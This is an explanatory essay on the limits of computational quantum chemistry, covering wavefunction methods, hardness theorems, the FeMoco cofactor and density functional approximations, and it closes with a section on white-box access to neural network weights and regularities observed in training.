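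For molecules in which several configurations matter, chemists often use the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a tensor network method. DMRG arranges the orbitals in a line and stores the wavefunction as a chain of small tables, one per orbital. Each table is linked to the next by an index with D possible values, which must represent all the correlation between the orbitals on its left and those on its right. The answer improves as D increases and becomes exact when D is large enough. The D required for a given accuracy depends on how strongly the two sides are entangled.

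Diffusion Monte Carlo uses no tables. It moves random samples of the electrons' positions according to a version of the Schrödinger equation in which everything except the ground state dies away. The statistical error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many samples. The wavefunction must change sign when two electrons trade places, so it has positive and negative regions. Practical calculations take the boundary between these regions from a less accurate method and hold it fixed, which introduces an error that more samples can't remove.

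The newest approach uses a neural network as the trial wavefunction. The network takes the positions of the electrons and returns a value of Ψ. In the procedure described in *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026), the program repeatedly samples positions from |Ψ|², calculates the energy there, and adjusts the weights to lower the average energy. Because of the variational principle, the training needs no experimental data. Orbformer, a network from Microsoft, was trained on about 22,000 small molecular fragments so that it would need only brief further training for each new molecule. *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions* (2025) reports that it reached chemical accuracy with about a hundredth of the computation earlier networks needed. According to *Benchmarking Simulacra AI's Quantum Accurate Synthetic Data Generation for Chemical Sciences* (2025), from a company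 that builds on Orbformer, its errors were below about 1 kilocalorie per mole for breaking bonds and for a common ring-forming reaction. But training can stop short of the ground state, and a low energy doesn't show how much lower the true one is.

### What the hardness theorems prove

None of these methods guarantees a limit on its error while using only a modest amount of computation. To study whether any method could, computer scientists mainly use QMA, the class of problems whose proposed answers a quantum computer can check quickly. A problem is QMA-hard if a fast way of solving it would also give a fast way of solving every problem in QMA. Most researchers believe that no computer, quantum or otherwise, can solve all QMA-hard problems quickly, though nobody has proved it.

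*Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proves that finding the ground-state energy of interacting electrons is QMA-hard if the magnetic field can be chosen separately at every site of a lattice. The proof encodes a known hard problem in the pattern of fields. No molecule sits in such a field, so *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021) removes the field and encodes the hard problem in the shapes of the orbitals instead. The paper describes this result as a "direct sharpening of Dirac's quote".

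Their hard cases are not molecules either. They contain electrons but no nuclei, and O'Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing would keep real electrons in the orbitals they chose. They left open whether the problem remains hard when only nuclei at fixed positions act on the electrons. Leimkuhler and colleagues report a recent claimed proof that it does, for nuclei in arbitrary arrangements and without restriction to a basis. Even if that proof is right, it allows arrangements in which real nuclei would never stay.

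All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every input (if the usual beliefs about QMA are right), but they leave open whether the molecules found in nature are among the hard inputs. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) warns that such results don't give "any indication of the distance from the wall". For example, Schuch and Verstraete proved that the Hartree–Fock problem, finding the best single configuration, is also hard in the worst case for ordinary computers, yet chemists run Hartree–Fock calculations every day with little trouble.

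Physics also gives a reason to doubt that ordinary molecules are the hard cases. A molecule that cools to its ground state in a fraction of a second is a quantum system, so a large enough quantum computer could presumably simulate the cooling. If a material never reaches its ground state, as glass doesn't, the ground-state energy doesn't describe it. This argument applies only to quantum computers, and a molecule that is easy for them could still be exponentially hard for ordinary computers.

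### Quantum computers and generic molecules

Lee and colleagues, who included researchers from the quantum-computing groups at Google and Amazon, looked for evidence of that combination. A quantum computer can store a molecule's wavefunction directly, using two quantum bits per orbital. The standard algorithm then measures an energy, but the probability of getting the ground-state energy equals the weight of the ground state in the starting state. The algorithm therefore needs a starting state in which that weight is large.

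They tested this on clusters of iron and sulphur from living cells. The weight of the best single configuration fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms. For a cluster of eight it was about one in ten million, so the algorithm would need millions of repetitions. Another way to prepare the state is to start from an easier Hamiltonian and slowly change it into the real one. Even for the smallest cluster, the time this took varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting point. Ordinary computers can help find a better starting state, but a method good enough for that may also be good enough to calculate the energy.

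They also looked for exponential growth in the computation that the best ordinary methods need, and found none in the systems they examined, which included the hydrocarbon chains and simplified models of magnetic materials with up to a thousand sites. They concluded that evidence for an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry "has yet to be found". This doesn't prove that ordinary computers are sufficient. The models leave out much of the detail of real materials, and computation that grows as a high power of the system's size may still be infeasible. The study also covered only ground-state energies, not how molecules change over time.

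Later work has found some evidence that quantum computers could outperform ordinary ones in chemistry. In *Barriers to dequantization of near-term molecular electronic structure methods* (2025), Leimkuhler and Whaley proved, assuming an unproven conjecture, that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum circuits designed for chemistry. But chemists want the energy, which they may be able to calculate without simulating the circuit. The newer algorithm by Leimkuhler and colleagues needs computation that grows roughly as the 4.8th power of the number of orbitals at best, compared with the seventh power for CCSD(T). It also has an error guarantee, provided that the gap between the ground state and the next state doesn't shrink as the molecule grows. They checked this assumption numerically on chains of up to 64 alanine units. The slower growth in computation would be a useful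 advantage for large molecules, though not an exponential one.

### The nitrogenase cofactor

The usual test case for quantum computing in chemistry is the FeMo-cofactor (FeMoco), the cluster where the enzyme nitrogenase turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Its core has seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon. The model used in most estimates has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which gives about 4 × 10³⁵ configurations, around half as many as benzene in the earlier example.

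Benzene is nevertheless a routine CCSD(T) calculation, whereas an earlier DMRG calculation on FeMoco had an estimated error of about 63 kilocalories per mole. The number of configurations is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. FeMoco is hard because its metal atoms have many unpaired electrons. Their spins can line up in 35 patterns, and for each pattern the electrons can be distributed among the iron atoms in many ways, which gives 78,750 candidate arrangements, many of them close in energy.

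In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that each low-energy state is fairly simple when described with suitable orbitals, which differ between the two spins. The main task was then to rank the 78,750 candidates. They used quick calculations to discard most of them and more demanding ones to compare the rest. For the best few, they extended coupled cluster to quadruple jumps and DMRG to a D of 18,000. The two methods gave energies about 0.6 kilocalories per mole apart. The paper's more cautious estimate of the uncertainty is 1.25 kilocalories per mole.

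That agreement depends on extrapolation. The lowest energy that DMRG actually reached was almost 9 kilocalories per mole above the final estimate, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory supports the extrapolations. They estimate that a DMRG calculation accurate enough to need no extrapolation would take 23 hours if it could use all of Frontier at full efficiency. A recent estimate for a quantum computer is 8.6 hours, but nobody has built the necessary hardware yet. Their work also provides much better starting states for quantum computation than the single configurations Lee and colleagues had tested.

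The result weakens the best-known argument that chemistry needs quantum computers, but it doesn't show that an ordinary computer can answer every question chemists have about nitrogenase. The model leaves out many orbitals and the motion of the protein. In a larger model with 404 orbitals, the two lowest spin patterns differed in energy by about 1.6 kilocalories per mole, but the method practical at that size can misorder patterns that are within about 5 kilocalories per mole of each other. Chemists therefore still don't know which pattern is the ground state. The calculation succeeded because people had recognised spin patterns as a useful way to organise the problem, which gives some support to the view that chemistry needs mid-level concepts.

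### Two reference methods that disagree

For the hydrogen molecule, experiments could show which calculation was wrong. The strength of the attraction between two large isolated molecules is much harder to measure, so chemists instead compare CCSD(T) with diffusion Monte Carlo. The two methods make different approximations, so close agreement suggests that both are right.

*Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods* (Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison for 17 pairs of molecules. The calculations took about a million hours of processor time for each method. The table gives some of the interaction energies in kilocalories per mole. More negative values mean stronger attraction, and the last column gives the difference that remains after allowing for both error bars.

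| Complex | Atoms | CCSD(T) | Diffusion Monte Carlo | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two benzenes, stacked | 24 | −2.67 ± 0.07 | −2.38 ± 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Two octadecane chains | 112 | −11.0 ± 0.2 | −11.4 ± 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Two coronenes (flat, seven-ring molecules) | 72 | −20.6 ± 0.6 | −18.1 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| DNA base pair on a larger carbon sheet | 101 | −28.7 ± 1.0 | −24.2 ± 1.3 | 2.2 |
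| Buckyball (C₆₀) inside a carbon ring | 132 | −41.7 ± 1.7 | −31.1 ± 1.4 | 7.6 |

The methods agreed for all nine of the smaller pairs and five of the eight larger ones. Size alone doesn't explain the exceptions, since the octadecane chains have more atoms than the coronenes. A gap of 8 kilocalories per mole can change the predicted strength of binding at room temperature by a factor of up to a million, according to the preprint *Interactions between Large Molecules* (2020). Al-Hamdani and colleagues also tried two methods based on density functional theory, which need less computation. One consistently matched CCSD(T) and the other matched Monte Carlo, so a chemist with only one reference method would have picked whichever of the two agreed with it.

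Researchers have since proposed two explanations, which attribute the disagreement to different methods. Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules*, traced it to the way CCSD(T) estimates triple jumps, which makes large, easily polarised molecules attract each other too strongly. Modifying the estimate brought the coupled cluster results closer to the Monte Carlo values. The preprint claimed to have found "the source" of the discrepancies, which the published version, *Understanding discrepancies in noncovalent interaction energies from wavefunction theories for large molecules* (2025), changed to "the main source".

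*Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems* (2026) disputes even that. It compares CCSD(T) with a more complete version of coupled cluster, extrapolating from series of steadily larger pairs of molecules. The estimated error of CCSD(T) is at most 4.5 per cent for the buckyball complex and 3.5 per cent for the coronenes, much smaller than the respective differences of about 25 and 12 per cent between the two reference methods. These error estimates assume that the more complete version is close to exact. *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* (2025) attributes the disagreement in hydrogen-bonded systems to the fixed boundaries in the Monte Carlo method. Both methods may well contribute to the disagreement, in different molecules or even in the same one.

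Everyone in this dispute starts from the same Hamiltonian, so the dispute is about how to solve the equation and gives no reason to doubt the equation itself. But it weakens one argument for Dirac's claim, the argument that errors disappear as chemists improve their approximations, because chemists have no agreed value for these complexes to measure the errors against.

### What "in principle" still asserts

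The claim that some large molecule's exact energy follows from the Schrödinger equation would still mean something even if no computer anyone could build would ever calculate it. The Hamiltonian of a stable molecule determines a lowest energy, and full configuration interaction with larger and larger bases would approach that energy by mechanical steps. In the same way, the rules of chess determine whether perfect play leads to a draw or to a win for one side, even though nobody has worked out which. The hardness theorems concern how many steps a calculation needs, and they don't imply that the answer is undefined or depends on some further law of chemistry.

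Kohn's test seems too strict. It rejects as illegitimate any wavefunction that nobody could record, so it would also rule out deriving a protein's properties from its wavefunction. Yet mathematicians prove things about infinite collections of numbers without listing them, and chemists can derive an energy from a wavefunction that they never write down in full.

Without the calculation, chemists can't check the claim directly. They have to extrapolate from smaller molecules and rely on approximate results that converge as the methods improve. For the buckyball in its ring, the approximate results haven't converged, and there is no clean measurement to compare them with.

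## Density functional theory as an exact theorem with tuned approximations

Most chemists use density functional theory (DFT) and rarely run CCSD(T) or DMRG. DFT replaces the wavefunction with the electron density ρ(**r**), which reduces the number of coordinates for water's ten electrons from thirty to three. According to *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (2018), more than 30,000 scientific papers a year use the standard form of the theory.

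A theorem guarantees that the electron density determines the exact ground-state energy. But it doesn't give a usable formula, so chemists have to approximate one term of the energy, often with coefficients fitted to data. So people can disagree about whether a successful DFT calculation derives a chemical fact from quantum mechanics.

### The Hohenberg–Kohn theorem

Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn published the theorem in 1964. If the nuclei are fixed, two molecules with the same number of electrons differ only in the external potential v(**r**), the energy an electron has at each point because of the nuclei. The kinetic energy and the repulsion between electrons take the same form in both. If the density determines v, it determines the whole Hamiltonian, and with it every property of the molecule.

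The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two potentials, v and v′, differ by more than a constant but give the same ground-state density ρ. Call their Hamiltonians H and H′, their ground states Ψ and Ψ′, and their lowest energies E and E′. The ground states must differ, because if one function solved both Schrödinger equations, subtracting one from the other would show that v and v′ differ only by a constant.

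Now use Ψ′ as a trial wavefunction for H. By the variational principle its energy must lie above E (assuming that H has only one ground state). H and H′ differ only in the potential, and the average potential energy depends only on the density, so

$$E < E' + \int (v - v')\,\rho\; d^3r$$

Using Ψ as a trial wavefunction for H′ gives the same inequality with the roles exchanged:

$$E' < E + \int (v' - v)\,\rho\; d^3r$$

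Adding the two lines cancels the integrals and leaves E + E′ < E + E′. That is impossible, so two such potentials can't share a ground-state density.

For a molecule, the Hamiltonian follows directly from the positions and charges of the nuclei and the number of electrons, and the exact electron density gives all three. The density has a sharp peak at each nucleus, and the steepness of the peak gives the charge of that nucleus. Integrating the density over all space gives the number of electrons.

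It follows that there is a universal functional F[ρ], a rule that takes any density and returns the kinetic and repulsion energy of the electrons. The ground-state energy is the lowest value of

$$F[\rho] + \int v\,\rho\; d^3r$$

over all possible densities. F is the same for water, a protein and a block of iron. In 1979 the American chemist Mel Levy gave an explicit definition of it: among all wavefunctions with the density ρ, find the one with the lowest kinetic and repulsion energy. But that search brings back the wavefunctions the theory was supposed to avoid. Schuch and Verstraete's hardness proof also applies here, because calculating F for every density is QMA-hard.

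### The Kohn–Sham equations

The kinetic energy is especially hard to obtain from the density. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham solved most of this problem by introducing imaginary electrons that don't repel one another but have the same density as the real ones. Each imaginary electron has its own orbital, so its kinetic energy is easy to calculate. They then divided the energy into four parts:

$$E[\rho] = T_s[\rho] + \int v\,\rho\; d^3r + J[\rho] + E_{xc}[\rho]$$

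T_s is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons, and the integral is the attraction to the nuclei. J is the repulsion between electrons, calculated as if they formed a smooth cloud of charge that repels itself. The last term, E_xc, is the exchange–correlation functional, which Kohn and Sham defined as whatever is left over. It contains exchange (the effect of Ψ's change of sign when two electrons trade places), correlation, and the difference between T_s and the true kinetic energy. For water, E_xc is roughly a tenth of the total energy, but more than twenty times the energy that holds the three atoms together.

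The orbitals φᵢ obey equations for one electron at a time:

$$\left(-\frac{\hbar^2}{2m}\nabla^2 + v + v_J + v_{xc}\right)\varphi_i = \varepsilon_i\,\varphi_i, \qquad \rho = \sum_i |\varphi_i|^2$$

Here v_J and v_xc are the rates at which J and E_xc change when the density changes at a point. These potentials depend on the density, which depends on the orbitals, so the program works in a loop. It usually starts by adding up the densities of the separate atoms. From this guess it calculates the potentials, solves for the orbitals, and works out a new density. It mixes the new density with the old one and repeats until the density stops changing. For water, each round gives five orbitals with two electrons in each.

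Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that the computing time for density functional theory grows with the cube of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 8, compared with 128 for CCSD(T). With the exact E_xc, the self-consistent loop would arrive at the exact density and energy.

Kohn and Sham themselves proposed the first approximation to E_xc, the local density approximation (LDA). It treats every small region of a molecule as part of a uniform electron gas, whose E_xc theorists know. Later functionals also use the steepness of the density, then a measure of the orbitals' kinetic energy at each point, and then exact exchange, which the program calculates from whole orbitals as in Hartree–Fock theory. Functionals that include exact exchange are called hybrids. Chemists call this sequence "Jacob's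 ladder". Trushin and Kühne (2026) point out in *Beyond the Ground State* that higher rungs require more computation but are not more accurate for every system.

### Three coefficients

The best-known hybrid is B3LYP:

$$E_{xc} = E_x^{\text{LDA}} + a_0\left(E_x^{\text{exact}} - E_x^{\text{LDA}}\right) + a_x\,\Delta E_x^{\text{B88}} + E_c^{\text{VWN}} + a_c\left(E_c^{\text{LYP}} - E_c^{\text{VWN}}\right)$$

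$$a_0 = 0.20, \qquad a_x = 0.72, \qquad a_c = 0.81$$

The first three terms, for exchange, mix the local approximation with 20 per cent exact exchange and 72 per cent of the Canadian chemist Axel Becke's 1988 correction for the steepness of the density. The remaining terms mix two formulas for correlation, one for the uniform gas (VWN) and one by Lee, Yang and Parr (LYP).

Becke chose the three coefficients in 1993 by a least-squares fit to 116 values: 56 atomization energies (the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms), 42 ionization energies, 8 proton affinities and the total energies of 10 light atoms. His functional used a correlation formula by John Perdew and Yue Wang. In 1994 Philip Stephens and his colleagues replaced that formula with LYP to make B3LYP, and kept Becke's coefficients without refitting them. Some programs also use different versions of the VWN formula, so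 their B3LYP energies differ slightly.

Physics did suggest the form. E_xc is an average over an imagined process in which the repulsion between electrons rises from zero to full strength while the density stays fixed. At the start, with no repulsion, the quantity being averaged equals exact exchange, so some exact exchange belongs in the formula. In 1996 Perdew, Matthias Ernzerhof and Kieron Burke argued on theoretical grounds for a quarter, the share used in the functional PBE0, whereas Becke got a fifth from his data.

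### Fitting or constraints

Donald Truhlar's group at the University of Minnesota took fitting much further. Its functionals have flexible formulas with dozens of coefficients, which the group fitted to large collections of known energies. M06-2X is one of the most widely used.

Perdew and others have instead relied on facts they can prove about the exact functional without knowing its formula. For example, halving a density's width in every direction must double the exact exchange energy. The local approximation meets this condition because its exchange energy is proportional to the integral of ρ^(4/3). Halving the width makes ρ eight times as large, so ρ^(4/3) becomes sixteen times as large in an eighth of the volume, and the integral doubles.

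SCAN, which Jianwei Sun, Adrienn Ruzsinszky and Perdew published in 2015, satisfies all 17 known constraints that a functional of its type can satisfy. They set its remaining coefficients using systems without chemical bonds, such as the uniform electron gas and noble-gas atoms, so its accuracy for bonded molecules comes from prediction rather than fitting.

Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, report that fitted functionals tend to do better for molecules, for which developers have plenty of accurate data. Functionals built on general physical principles tend to be more reliable for solids, which are more varied and have less reference data.

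### Better energies from worse densities

The exact functional would give the exact density as well as the exact energy. Michael Medvedev and four colleagues used this to test the field's progress in *Density Functional Theory Is Straying From The Path Toward The Exact Functional* (2017). They calculated the densities of 14 atoms and positive ions with 128 functionals, old and new. They then compared each density, its gradient, and its Laplacian, which measures how the gradient changes from point to point, with results from coupled cluster theory.

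Calculated densities and energies both improved for decades, but in the early 2000s the densities began to get worse while the energies kept improving. Medvedev attributes the reversal to flexible functionals whose developers chose forms that suited fitting. Luise and colleagues explain that the error in a calculated energy has two parts, one that the functional would produce even with the exact density and one that comes from using the wrong density. Fitting only to energies can make the two parts cancel, so the energies can improve while the densities get worse.

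Kasper Kepp, a chemist at the Technical University of Denmark, replied within a month in *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* (2017). He objected that the conclusion depends on very compact, highly charged ions. Thirteen of the 14 species have only two or four electrons, and only beryllium and neon are neutral. One of the ions is neon with eight of its ten electrons removed. Kepp added that the decline came from one group's functionals, while other recent ones did well, and that Medvedev's team had compared density errors in these ions with energy errors in other systems. In *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017), he argued that functionals can approach exactness indirectly.

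Two of Medvedev's co-authors, Sun and Perdew, had developed SCAN, and the result favours their approach. Tests on molecules are less clear-cut. Luise and colleagues compared dipole moments, which depend on how the density is spread over a whole molecule, for 151 structures. The typical error was about 9 per cent for r²SCAN (a numerically smoother version of SCAN), 8 per cent for M06-2X, 7 per cent for B3LYP and 6 per cent for ωB97M-V, a hybrid from 2016 with 12 fitted coefficients. So fitting doesn't always damage the density, but Medvedev's result still shows that good energies alone are weak evidence that a functional resembles the exact one.

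### One electron and two protons

The hydrogen molecular ion, H₂⁺, has two protons and one electron. The Schrödinger equation is easy to solve for it, yet common functionals get its energy badly wrong when the protons are far apart. The electron can then be on one proton or shared equally between the two. In either case, the exact energy is that of a hydrogen atom and a separate proton.

A single electron doesn't repel itself, so E_xc has to cancel J exactly. Whether it does can be worked out from the known density of the hydrogen atom. When half the electron is on each proton, each half has a quarter of the original self-repulsion, so J falls to a half. But local exchange depends on the 4/3 power of the density, and it falls only to 2 × (½)^(4/3), or 0.79 of its original value. In kilocalories per mole:

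| | Whole electron on one proton | Half on each of two distant protons |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repulsion, J | +196.1 | +98.1 |
| Exact E_xc | −196.1 | −98.1 |
| Local approximation to exchange | −168.2 | −133.5 |
| Error of the local approximation | +27.9 | −35.4 |

The two arrangements should have equal energies, but the local approximation puts the one with the shared electron about 63 kilocalories per mole lower, which is nearly the entire bond energy of H₂⁺ (64). Replacing a fifth of the local exchange with exact exchange removes a fifth of the error, and B3LYP, which makes this replacement, is still off by roughly 50 for this ion. Hartree–Fock theory is exact for this ion, although it is much less accurate than B3LYP for most molecules.

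SCAN's constraints don't prevent the error either, because no formula that uses only the density and orbitals near each point can cancel J for every one-electron density. In ordinary chemistry, the same error tends to make functionals spread electrons over too many atoms. It also often makes reaction barriers too low, because electrons in a half-broken bond are spread out in a similar way.

### From energy errors to reaction rates

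The rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the height of its barrier. An error of δ in the barrier multiplies the calculated rate by

$$e^{\delta/RT}$$

or divides it by the same factor, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature RT is 0.593 kilocalories per mole. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole therefore changes the rate by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 changes it by a factor of about 160.

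The next table shows errors, in kilocalories per mole, that Luise and colleagues report on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical energies. The self-interaction column covers problems like stretched H₂⁺, and the last row is Skala, a functional that uses a neural network.

| Functional | Weighted error, all 55 sets | Mean error, 76 barriers | Same error as a factor in the rate | Mean error, self-interaction set |
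|---|---|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | 7.25 | 7.01 | 140,000 | 18.2 |
| B3LYP | 6.38 | 5.10 | 5,500 | 18.1 |
| M06-2X | 4.83 | 1.22 | 8 | 8.7 |
| ωB97M-V | 3.23 | 1.33 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Skala | 2.80 | 1.75 | 19 | 12.7 |

Fitting clearly helps with barriers, although M06-2X has an advantage on this set because Truhlar's group compiled most of the barriers and drew on them when fitting its functionals. Chemists often care about the ratios of rates for similar reactions, and part of the error cancels in those ratios.

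Plata and Singleton (2015), in *A Case Study of the Mechanism of Alcohol-Mediated Morita Baylis–Hillman Reactions*, tested whether such calculations can determine how a reaction happens. In the Morita Baylis–Hillman reaction, an amine helps join an aldehyde to an acrylate, a small molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond. Of the 11 computational papers already published on it, seven examined how a proton moves from carbon to oxygen late in the reaction. All seven supported a "proton shuttle", in which an alcohol molecule takes the proton and passes on another in a single step.

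Plata and Singleton made some of the intermediates separately, followed deuterium from the solvent into the molecules, and measured rates between −21 and 64 °C. They found that the solvent, methanol, gives a proton to the oxygen, and the negative ion left behind then takes one from the carbon, with no proton shuttle.

They also calculated the whole mechanism with B3LYP and M06-2X, using common ways of treating the solvent and entropy. The predicted energy of the transition state for the proton's removal varied by 48 kilocalories per mole, which corresponds to 35 orders of magnitude in the rate. One version of the B3LYP calculation predicted that the reaction wouldn't work. They concluded that computations help to interpret observations but "fail utterly as a replacement for experiment". Winter (2015), in the commentary *Making a bad calculation*, called the computed energies and mechanism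 "not even wrong".

The functionals caused only part of this. The largest errors came from treating methanol as a uniform medium instead of individual molecules. With B3LYP, that put the energy of the charged particles in the true mechanism almost 40 kilocalories per mole too high, so the earlier studies could hardly have found it. Correcting the functional with a higher-level calculation on a small model reaction reduced this error by only 3.4 kilocalories per mole, and increased the M06-2X error by 7.5. Plata and Singleton also say that charged intermediates made the reaction a difficult case, though no harder than many that chemists study by computer. *Mechanism and reactivity in the Morita–Baylis–Hillman reaction* accepts that the earlier calculations failed and proposes a more accurate model, checked against coupled cluster theory, though its developers already knew the experimental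 results.

### Functionals learned from data

In 2021 DeepMind published DM21, a neural network functional. DeepMind trained it partly on imaginary systems with fractions of an electron, to teach it to handle cases like stretched H₂⁺. Luise and colleagues report that its weighted error on GMTKN55 was 3.97 and that its training data included parts of that collection. Abdallah and colleagues say that high cost, numerical instability and poor transfer to new systems limited its practical use.

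Microsoft's Skala followed in 2025. The current version, Skala-1.1, has 385,217 weights. The network multiplies a simple exchange formula by a factor that depends on the density at many points, and the formula enforces a few exact constraints. Luise and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them calculated to CCSD(T) accuracy, using first fixed B3LYP densities and then the densities it produced in its own Kohn–Sham loop. During the second stage, its calculated dipole moments improved along with its energies, and their final error was about 4 per cent. This is some evidence against the kind of cancellation Medvedev's team worried about.

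Of the eight functionals compared, Skala had the lowest error on 32 of the 55 sets. On a graphics processor, its exchange–correlation step takes at most about 30 per cent longer than r²SCAN's, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala. In *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC*, Pöschel, Pototschnig and colleagues (2026) built Skala into a different program and got almost the same error on a smaller version of the benchmark, 1.255 kilocalories per mole against 1.243. This confirms that the software works as intended but isn't a new test of the functional.

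Skala's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. For 183 small molecules in which one configuration dominates, as in its training molecules, the mean error in the atomization energy is 0.92 kilocalories per mole. Including 17 molecules in which several configurations matter raises the mean to 1.23, which implies a mean error of about 4.5 for those 17. When trained on an earlier set that contained only stable structures and reaction paths, Skala predicted molecular shapes no better than much simpler functionals. Adding about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules corrected this. From the full training set, Skala also learned a constraint that nobody had built in, that correlation must increase the electrons' kinetic energy.

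Results for solids, which were absent from the training data, are mixed. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, calculated the energy that holds molecules together in 13 forms of ice, whose molecules are like those in the training data. The mean difference from diffusion Monte Carlo was about 0.3 kilocalories per mole. But Skala underestimated the spacing between atoms in all ten solids tested that are continuous networks of atoms or ions, including diamond, silicon and magnesium oxide, by about 1.6 per cent on average.

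Trushin and Kühne tested Skala on excited states, which the Hohenberg–Kohn theorem doesn't cover and which were also missing from the training data. Skala's mean error for the singlet states of 12 small molecules was 0.17 electronvolts (about 4 kilocalories per mole), compared with 0.41 to 0.51 for three conventional functionals. But PBE0 was more accurate for the gap between singlet and triplet states, because its errors for the two states largely cancelled. PBE0 was also more accurate when light moved an electron from one part of a molecule to another.

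Abdallah and colleagues' more basic objection is that Skala's energy depends on where the nuclei are as well as on the density, while the exact functional depends on the density alone. Skala has this dependence because it passes information between points through the atom they belong to. Their alternative, CIDER26SS, uses only features of the density, obeys exact rules for how energies change when a density is squeezed, and reproduces the uniform gas almost exactly. They tested it on carbon monoxide on platinum, where simpler functionals tend to place the molecule in a hollow between metal atoms but experiments find it directly above one.

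CIDER26SS predicted the right position even when its training set excluded all data on solid platinum and its surfaces. The training set still included other metals, so this was a fairly short extrapolation. CIDER26SS is less accurate than Skala for molecules, with a weighted error of 4.12 on GMTKN55, even though it was trained partly on GMTKN55.

Other models leave out the electrons and predict the energy and the force on each atom directly from the positions of the nuclei, so they need no Kohn–Sham loop. Meta's OMol25 dataset, described in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025), provides more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms for training such models. *UMA* (2025) describes a family of models trained partly on this data. According to *Platonic Transformers* (2025), OMol25 sets aside certain reactions, experimental crystal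 structures and negative ions to test models outside their training domain. All the reference energies come from the functional ωB97M-V, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce that functional's errors, including its typical error of 1.3 kilocalories per mole for barriers.

### Applied quantum mechanics or an empirical model

Most of a Kohn–Sham calculation is ordinary quantum mechanics. The attraction to the nuclei, the repulsion J and the kinetic energy T_s all come from known laws, without fitting. E_xc also has an exact value for each density, so a chemist who fits it is estimating a quantity that physics already determines. Physics can even explain some of the failures of approximate functionals, such as the one for H₂⁺.

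But the theorem doesn't support any particular approximation. Chemists can't derive a coefficient of 0.72 from it, or use it to predict how far off B3LYP will be for a new molecule. *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* says that the theory's claim to be first-principles is "diluted" by the hundreds of approximations available. With so many to choose from, someone can usually find one that matches a known result. Plata and Singleton write that some combination of methods would inevitably have given the right energies for the reaction they studied, but that this means little unless chemists had good reason to choose it beforehand. Similarly, tuning an AI system to remove known failures gives developers little evidence about the failures they haven't seen.

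The number of fitted coefficients is a poor guide to how empirical a functional is. B3LYP has only three in its mixing formula, but Becke obtained them mainly from laboratory measurements. Skala has hundreds of thousands, fitted to energies calculated from the Schrödinger equation. By Scerri's standard, which excludes experimental input, Skala is closer to a first-principles method than B3LYP, apart from the B3LYP densities used in its early training. Skala still extrapolates from its training molecules to the one the chemist is studying.

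A fitted functional is best described as an empirical estimate of one term in a quantum-mechanical calculation. Its successes mainly show that chemistry can be calculated in practice. They are weaker evidence that chemistry can be derived from quantum mechanics, because functionals such as M06-2X were fitted to data that included known reaction barriers. A coupled cluster calculation of the same barrier is better evidence if the result converges as the chemist includes higher electron excitations.

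## Three views on what full access to a network's weights gives

AI developers who adjust a neural network's weights change the system itself, whereas chemists who adjust the coefficients of a functional change only their description of a molecule. Developers have white-box access to their networks: they can read and change every weight and internal value, and can calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the output. No chemist has that much control over a molecule. Researchers disagree about how much this access helps with alignment, partly because some think people have to understand a network to make it safe, while others think being able to change it is enough.

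### Regularities in training

Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning. They expect researchers to get around it with a theory of training that they call "learning mechanics". It would predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's error rate, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They don't want it to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

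Their optimism rests on regularities that researchers have already found. One concerns gradient descent, the standard method of training. At each step, the program moves every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what the developer wants. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose there is only one weight, w, and the loss near its minimum is ½aw², where a is the curvature. The slope is aw, so one step gives

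$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta a w = (1-\eta a)\,w$$

If η is 0.1 and a is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w settles at the minimum. If a is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w overshoots further every time. The boundary is a = 2/η, which here is 20.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and his colleagues found that when each step uses all the training data, a network's largest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches this boundary, 2/η, and then hovers there. There was no obvious reason to expect this, since a real network has billions of weights and a different curvature in every direction. Theorists can explain why the rise stops, because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

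Another regularity saves developers money by letting them tune a small network and reuse the results for a large one. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, the number of units in each layer, so developers would otherwise have to search for it again at every size. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings with width so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant. Strictly, the theory describes networks of infinite width, and it doesn't fully account for how well the method works at ordinary widths.

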